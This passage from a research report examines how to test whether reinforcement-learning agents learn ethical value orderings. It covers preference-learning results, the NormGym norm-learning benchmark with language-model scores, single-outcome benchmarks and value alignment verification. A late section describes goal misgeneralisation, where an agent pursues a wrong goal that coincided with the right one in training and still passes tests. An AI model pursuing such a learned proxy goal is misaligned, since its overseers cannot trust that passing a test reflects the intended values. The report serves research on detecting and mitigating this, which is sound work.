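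The Firefighters society had 15 agents, three for each of the five outcomes. The table compares the new algorithm with an earlier one by some of the same researchers, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and with PbMORL, which learns from new comparisons but was not designed to find groups. The last column gives the hypervolume, which is higher when a set of policies is better and covers more of the possible trade-offs.

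| Method | Groups found | Agents' preferences reproduced | Hypervolume of the groups' policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed comparisons | 2 | 91.5% | 0 |
| PbMORL | 2 to 4 | 92.2% | 31.4 |
| New algorithm | 4 or 5 | 96.8% | 38.8 |
| Policies behind the simulated agents | 5 | – | 40.5 |

The method with fixed comparisons predicts preferences nearly as well as PbMORL, but the policies it leads to are useless because its rewards are wrong in situations the comparisons didn't cover. Predicting which of two behaviours an agent prefers is evidently easier than behaving as the agent would want, so a test of value-system learning should measure both.

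The preference score also hides differences between groups. The car society had 28 agents with 14 value systems. The new algorithm sorted the agents into only four to six groups, yet still reproduced 91% of their preferences. The two most similar groups disagreed about only 4% of the pairs on average, so an agent in the wrong group would barely lower the score. In some runs, two groups with different preferences had the same policy. As with the four actions, separate results for each value system would show which ones the algorithm had merged.

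### Which tests researchers use

Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed research published before January 2024 on training agents to behave ethically. From 605 search results they selected a few dozen papers (they give the total as 62 in one place and 48 in another) and sorted the examples in them into families:

| Family | Papers listed |
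|---|---|
| Sharing resources fairly | 7 |
| Abstract worlds with forbidden or preferred states | 6 |
| Finding a route despite conflicting goals or values | 10 |
| Sophisticated simulations | 2 |
| Other | 10 |

They found that teams rarely shared a test environment. Only resource sharing was used more widely, in forms ranging from foraging games to the distribution of water among communities. More papers use route-finding environments, but four of those ten come from the team behind the Public Civility Game, and two others use a version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts is wrong.

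Some of the examples hardly concern ethics. Vishwanath and colleagues mention a robot chef that learns to cook meals its owner will like. They also find it hard to say what makes a grid with forbidden areas an ethical problem rather than an ordinary safety problem.

When testing value orderings, the choice of comparison matters even more than the choice of example. The studies generally compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics, rather than with one that followed a different ethical framework. This can show that value-based rewards have an effect, but an agent with the wrong ordering may also beat an agent with no values. To tell orderings apart, the experimenter needs to train the same learner under several of them and compare the results.

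The metrics in the resource-sharing family have a similar weakness, since they measure whether the community can support all its members. If everyone survives both when the agents rank fairness second and when they rank achievement second, survival can't show which ordering they learned, but the number of apples each agent holds at the end might.

Some later studies come closer to telling value orderings apart. Woodgate and Ajmeri use a berry harvest to compare societies that follow different ethical principles, and behaviour in the Multivalued Car environment changes with the value ordering. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues reused the car environment from another team and adapted Firefighters from earlier work, so at least these two environments have been used beyond the studies that introduced them.

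### NormGym

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a more elaborate test of whether a newcomer can learn a hidden norm from the behaviour of others. The newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café or a clothing store, with five to nine scripted agents. It has its own task, such as ordering at the counter and leaving. Any agent that breaks the norm, including the newcomer, receives a sanction in the form of a red cross that everyone can see for one step.

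There are 50 norms in four families:

- Access (12 norms): where an agent may go, such as which door it may leave by
- Procedure (11): how or when it may act, such as which way round it must walk
- Coordination (16): how it must behave towards others, such as what shape a queue takes
- Allocation (11): who gets a shared resource, such as the order in which agents may claim seats

The norms are arbitrary so that a language model can't succeed by recalling customs from its training data. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm. It must then apply its final belief in new episodes, half of them in a layout it hasn't seen. It succeeds only if it completes the whole task without violating the norm.

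Li and colleagues mainly tested large language models. These are the success rates in the familiar layouts, in percent:

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | Task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 90.3 |
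| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 99.7 |
| Planner that ignores the norm | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The difficulty is mostly in discovering the norm, since GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds about twice as often when it is given the norm at the start. Claude Opus 5's success rate fell only slightly on new layouts, to 51.3%. Human participants reached 88%, but this counts only the best performance on each norm, so a typical person would probably do worse.

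The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from those of others, and hardly at all from seeing others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves break this supposed norm without being sanctioned, but revised its belief only after it was sanctioned for a move of its own. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer would have lowered its confidence in such a norm after each of those moves, though it started with a list of candidate norms. Li and colleagues also trained a small language model on some of the norms. Its success rate on other norms from the same families rose from 0 to at most 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from others' behaviour.

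NormGym tests whether agents learn norms, not how they order values. Because the norms are arbitrary, an agent's score depends only on compliance and task success. Two agents with opposite value orderings would get the same score if both finished their tasks and obeyed the norm. Some allocation norms make access to doors or seats depend on an agent's social group. An agent that put fairness first might have good reason to break such a norm, but this would count as a failure in NormGym.

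A test of value orderings could still use the controls from Li and colleagues' test. They built every episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm, which is why the planner that ignores the norm never succeeds. A designer could likewise check that no agent with a single fixed behaviour does well across all the orderings. A test with the four actions would fail this check, because always choosing a1 is right half the time. With the six actions, such an agent would succeed at most one time in six. Telling an agent the ordering, as Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, would show whether the agent fails because it doesn't know the ordering or because it can't act on it.

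## When a benchmark with a single right outcome is enough

In a single-outcome benchmark, every value ordering under consideration prescribes the same outcome, so an agent's success can't show which ordering it has learned. Such a benchmark can still be enough to test whether a new algorithm learns from value-based rewards at all, which a researcher may want to know first.

Nobody appears to have defended benchmarks with a single right outcome in print, so the case for them below is this report's own analysis. The nearest published description is in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang, Xiong and Zhang, 2026). They call objectives aligned if a single policy is optimal for every preference among them, but they study how fast agents learn, not what a benchmark can prove.

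### Adding a fifth action

Take the environment with one state and four actions again, and add an action a5 with the rewards (5, 4, 8):

| Action | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| a2 | 1 | −2 | 8 |
| a3 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| a4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| a5 | 5 | 4 | 8 |

No action beats a5 on any value, and every other action is worse than a5 on at least one. All six orderings therefore prescribe a5, whereas before they were split between a1, a3 and a4. Any positive weights also select a5. For example, a5 beats a1 by nine times the weight of value 3, and it beats a3 by the combined weights of values 1 and 2. Because a5 involves no trade-off between values, the designer can skip ethical embedding.

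Zhang and colleagues measure disagreement between objectives with a *conflict coefficient*. They take a set of policies that includes a best one for every preference, average how often these policies take each action in each state, and calculate how far the most unusual policy is from that average. With the original actions, the set contains three policies, which always choose a1, a3 and a4 respectively. Each policy always takes an action that the average policy takes a third of the time, so the coefficient is 1 / (1/3) − 1 = 2, the maximum for three policies. With a5, the set contains only one policy, so the coefficient is 0.

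They also prove an upper limit on how much return an agent loses while learning to serve preferences that vary between episodes. The limit grows with the square root of 1 plus the coefficient, so reducing the coefficient from 2 to 0 divides the limit by about 1.7, other things being equal. A single-outcome benchmark is probably easier for such an agent, as well as less informative.

### Four premises

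Suppose ten newly trained agents all choose a5. A researcher could conclude that the learning method works, given four premises:

1. The claim is only that the method learns what its rewards prescribe.
2. The researcher knows the right outcome independently of the learner.
3. Agents without value-based rewards miss that outcome.
4. The agents didn't reach it by chance or by an easier route.

If all four are true, the value-based rewards are the best explanation for the agents' choice. But any of them can be false.

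The first is false if the researcher claims that the agents follow a particular ordering. Suppose the designer wants the ordering 3, 1, 2, but a programming error changes it to 2, 1, 3. With the original four actions, an agent that strictly follows the wrong ordering would choose a1 instead of a3, and get −1 instead of 8 on the most important value. With five actions, it chooses a5 and passes. Repeating the test doesn't reveal the error, because agents with either ordering choose a5 every time.

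The second premise is false if the "right" outcome comes from a training run that went wrong. In the fallen branch example, where lifting the branch takes two agents, a researcher might train reference agents to find out what ethical behaviour looks like. If these agents learn to stay where they are, new agents that also stay will match them, and the neighbour will remain trapped. A search for the lowest sufficient ethical weight would then return zero, since selfish agents stay too. With only five actions, the researcher can work out the right answer by hand instead of training reference agents.

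The third premise is a problem for the five-action example. Suppose value 1 is achievement, the agent's own goal, and the control agents get only that reward. Actions a1, a4 and a5 all earn 5, so an agent that breaks ties at random picks a5 a third of the time. Different numbers wouldn't solve this. If an ordering with achievement first prescribes an outcome, no other outcome can be better for achievement, so a selfish agent has no reason to avoid it. Therefore, if every ordering agrees, including those with achievement first, the control can't be relied on to fail.

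The solution is to exclude orderings that put achievement first, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues already do. If the designer changes the rewards for a1 to (6, 3, −1), a selfish agent always picks a1. The four orderings that start with value 2 or value 3 still select a5. Positive weights also select a5 as long as value 2 or value 3 has at least as much weight as achievement.

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) includes a control of this kind. Two agents learned a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. One learned from the task reward alone, while the other also got rewards for predictable outcomes, value alignment and awareness of which side had the advantage. Only the second agent did about as well as a language model that used the same three principles. The extra rewards therefore made a difference, but the agent got all three together,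 so we can't tell from this comparison which ones it needed.

The five actions have the same weakness. An agent that gets no reward for value 2 still always chooses a5, because a5 is the only action with the best score on both other values. To show that agents learn from each value, the researcher has to remove the values one at a time, in an environment where each removal leads to a mistake.

Chance is the easiest explanation to exclude. An agent that picks one of five actions at random has a 20% chance of picking a5, and the chance that ten such agents all do so is about one in ten million. Shortcuts are harder to exclude because the researcher has to think of them first. If a5 is always last on the list, for example, an agent may learn to take the last action regardless of the reward, so the order should vary. Li and colleagues used arbitrary norms in NormGym so that agents could not succeed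 by recalling familiar customs.

### Which mistakes the benchmark reveals

Suppose a designer intends to give all three values positive weights and makes one of the following mistakes. In the first five rows, the weights are otherwise equal.

| Mistake | What the agent learns to choose |
|---|---|
| The reward for value 2 has the wrong sign | a2 |
| The reward for value 3 has the wrong sign | a1 |
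| The reward for value 1 has the wrong sign | a3 or a5, which tie |
| The reward for value 3 is missing | a1 or a5, which tie |
| The reward for value 1 or value 2 is missing | a5 |
| The weights are positive but in the wrong order | a5 |

The benchmark therefore reveals some serious mistakes but not a scrambled ordering. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) explain that success proves little about an agent's values because infinitely many reward functions lead to the same optimal policy. They call a robot exactly value-aligned in an environment if its policy is optimal there under the human's reward function. By this definition, an agent with the scrambled ordering is exactly value-aligned while a5 is available, and its misalignment appears only when a5 is unavailable.

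The researcher can therefore learn more from the benchmark by removing a5 after training and letting the agent choose again. A Q-learning agent already has estimates for the other four actions, so it doesn't need more training if it has tried them often enough. With weights of 3, 1 and 4 for values 1, 2 and 3, it chooses a3, which is the correct action when the values are ranked 3, 1, 2.

An agent can fail this extra test even if it has learned correctly. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 are good enough for the ordering 1, 2, 3 with all five actions available, but once a5 is removed they favour a3, although the ordering prescribes a1. The fault is then in the weights, which the designer chose for an environment where they hardly mattered.

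### Matching the test to the claim

The least demanding adequate test depends on what the researcher wants to claim:

| Claim about the method | Least test needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It learns what its rewards prescribe | A single-outcome benchmark with a known answer, several training runs and a control without value-based rewards | Five actions, with a1 changed to (6, 3, −1) |
| It obeys a given ordering | An environment where every other ordering under consideration prescribes something else | Four actions and the ordering 1, 3, 2, the only one that prescribes a4 |
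| Its behaviour changes when the ordering changes | The same learner, trained under two orderings that prescribe different outcomes | Four actions, where 3, 1, 2 should lead to a3 and 2, 1, 3 to a1 |
| It generalises | Environments that the agent hasn't trained in, including new conflicts between values | Training with five actions and testing without a5 |

Each of these is a minimum. A learner that always chooses a4 would appear to obey the ordering 1, 3, 2, and only a test with a second ordering would expose it. Correct behaviour under two orderings doesn't guarantee correct behaviour under the other four.

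The last claim is the hardest to support. Brown and colleagues prove that two carefully constructed environments can be enough to verify alignment, within a chosen tolerance, in every environment with the same states and reward function, even if the actions and their effects differ. But the proof assumes that the tester can build any environment and inspect the agent's whole policy in it. It also assumes that the agent acts optimally for some reward function, which trained agents often don't.

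Their practical tests are also short. In one grid world, the agent gets 50 for the goal, −1 for an ordinary cell and −50 for water. Two questions are enough to test whether the agent would rather reach the goal than keep wandering, and whether it would rather wander than enter the water. In a driving simulation with artificial preferences, one six-question test was 100% accurate. A pilot test based on real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

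In these tests, researchers ask agents which of two paths they prefer. Watching what agents do is less conclusive, because an agent that chooses well once may choose differently next time. Researchers who can only watch an agent should therefore test it in many new environments. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier research for concentrating on static environments. It tested leading algorithms across varied environments and found that they generalised only to a limited extent.

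### The Ethical Gathering Game

The Ethical Gathering Game meets the four premises fairly well. The whole group survived much less often when control agents were trained with an ethical weight of zero than when agents had ethical rewards, so the reward matters. The reference policy comes from training and could be wrong, but survival is an independent check, since no society can do better than keeping everyone alive. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues also examined how agents' stocks changed over the season and confirmed that the agents survived through donations, as intended.

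The game has only one moral value, beneficence. If achievement may not come first, the only possible ordering is beneficence, then achievement, so the game can't show whether agents are sensitive to a ranking of several moral values.

A designer could change this by adding sustainability as a value, so that leaving the last apples on a tree to let more grow counts as good. When the trees are nearly bare and a neighbour is starving, an agent that ranks beneficence first should pick an apple and donate it, while one that ranks sustainability first should leave it. The designer would need a separate reference policy for each ranking of the values, and a new way to find the weights, because the binary search adjusts only one weight.

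Whether the simulated street with pedestrians and bumps has a single right outcome depends on where achievement may rank among the agent's values. If achievement always comes last, the same policy is right whether safety or comfort comes first. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) argues for putting it last because achievement belongs more naturally to self-interest than to morality. The agent would then choose the most rational of the moral policies. If achievement may rank above comfort, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues allow, the street can be a discriminating environment, where the right policy depends on how the values are ranked.

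### People and agents in the ultimatum game

Mercuur and colleagues compared simulated agents with people dividing money in the ultimatum game, so the right outcome was whatever people did, fair or not. The human data came from five earlier experiments with 5,950 demands and replies in total. In the simulations, 16 agents made demands and 16 responded, and the amount to divide was always 1,000.

They built four models. In the first, agents care only about money but learn from experience. In the second, agents weigh wealth against fairness. In the third, they do what they think others expect of them. The fourth is a mixed society in which some agents always follow their values and others always follow norms. These are the first-round results for people and for the first three models:

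| | Average demand | Demands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People | 562 (95% interval 547–576) | 81% (76–85%) |
| Agents that want money | 551 | 60% |
| Agents with values | 561 | 82% |
| Agents with norms | 494 | 50% |

If Mercuur and colleagues had looked only at the average demand, the agents that want money would have passed, since their average of 551 is within the human interval. They fail because they refuse far too many demands. The mixed society also matched people on both measures, provided few of its agents followed norms, so the first round can't show whether people use values alone or a mixture of values and norms.

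The match is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Mercuur and colleagues adjusted two numbers to fit the data: the average preference for wealth over fairness and how much that preference varies between agents. They tried about 80,000 combinations and reported the one closest to human play. They acknowledge that the result depends on these settings and suggest checking them against measurements of people's values.

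Over ten rounds, people demand slightly more, while their acceptance rate first falls a little and then rises. Agents with fixed values can't reproduce this because they never change. Agents with norms match the demands well, but their acceptance rate drops to about half after the first round. By then, each responder has seen one demand and treats it as the most others may ask for, so it rejects the next demand if it is higher, which happens about half the time.

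The mixed society did best. With about ten norm-followers among the 32 agents, most of its averages were within the human intervals. But it did not reproduce how responders learn, particularly the rise in acceptance after the fifth round. In some settings, the money-driven agents matched these changes better, although their averages were wrong. A model can therefore match people's average behaviour without changing as they do, and only the second scenario showed this.

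### Goals that coincide in training

Agents can also learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. A mouse trained to find cheese in a maze may learn to go to the top left corner instead if the cheese is nearly always there. The difference shows only when someone moves the cheese and the mouse still runs skilfully to the corner. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. demonstrated such failures in 2022 and introduced the term *goal misgeneralisation*.

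*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalises the problem. It calls a maze *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the right one, so training there never discourages an agent from pursuing the wrong goal. The state with five actions is non-distinguishing for any two value orderings, since every ordering leads to a5.

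A few training mazes with the cheese outside the corner may not correct a mouse that always runs to the corner. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training mazes, and training stops once the mouse's average return is within 0.02 of the best possible. Always running to the corner falls short of the best average by at most 0.01, so training may stop while the mouse still does this. If the cheese is outside the corner in 90% of later mazes, and the mouse falls short of the best return by more than 0.5 in each of those, its average shortfall is more than 0.45.

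Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against an adversary that looks for mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible return. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow it. They prove that if training brings the worst shortfall within a small tolerance of its lowest achievable value, the mouse's return will stay within the same tolerance of the best possible in any later mixture of these mazes. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than training on randomly chosen mazes, but they still sometimes failed.

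The adversary can help only if it has distinguishing mazes to choose from and the rewards in them are correct. If it could vary the five-action state but never remove or worsen a5, it could not expose a scrambled ordering.

The scrambled ordering and the mouse need different remedies. The agent with the scrambled ordering correctly learns a reward that the designer got wrong, while the mouse has a correct reward but learns something else from it. Either agent can pass a single-outcome benchmark, so a researcher who later sees one fail should check both the reward and what the agent has learned from it.

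### Starting with a simple benchmark

Small benchmarks remain useful because researchers can solve them exactly with little computation. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues estimate that their embedding algorithm would need less than two seconds for Deep Sea Treasure or Fruit Tree, two common test environments with fewer than 500 states. They estimate five hours for Four-Room, which has almost 700,000 states. That figure is probably much too high, because it comes from a grid with seven objectives and Four-Room has three. With an exact solution, a researcher can check whether the agent's returns are correct, not just whether they have improved.

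Mistakes are also easier to trace. If an agent with five actions learns a2, the first thing to check is the sign of the reward for value 2. It is much harder to find out why the inefficient agent did so badly among the independent learners in the rich society of the Ethical Gathering Game. The reference agents shared their networks, while each independent learner had its own. The two groups also used different algorithms and combined the two rewards differently. To find the cause, a researcher would have to change one of these at a time and retrain the agents, which takes tens of millions of steps per attempt.

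A single-outcome benchmark is therefore worth running before a discriminating one. An agent that fails when the values conflict may have the wrong ordering, or it may be unable to learn from value-based rewards at all. If an agent reliably chooses a5 when it is available, and a1 instead of a3 when it isn't, it has evidently learned from its rewards, so the researcher can go on to check the ordering and the weights.
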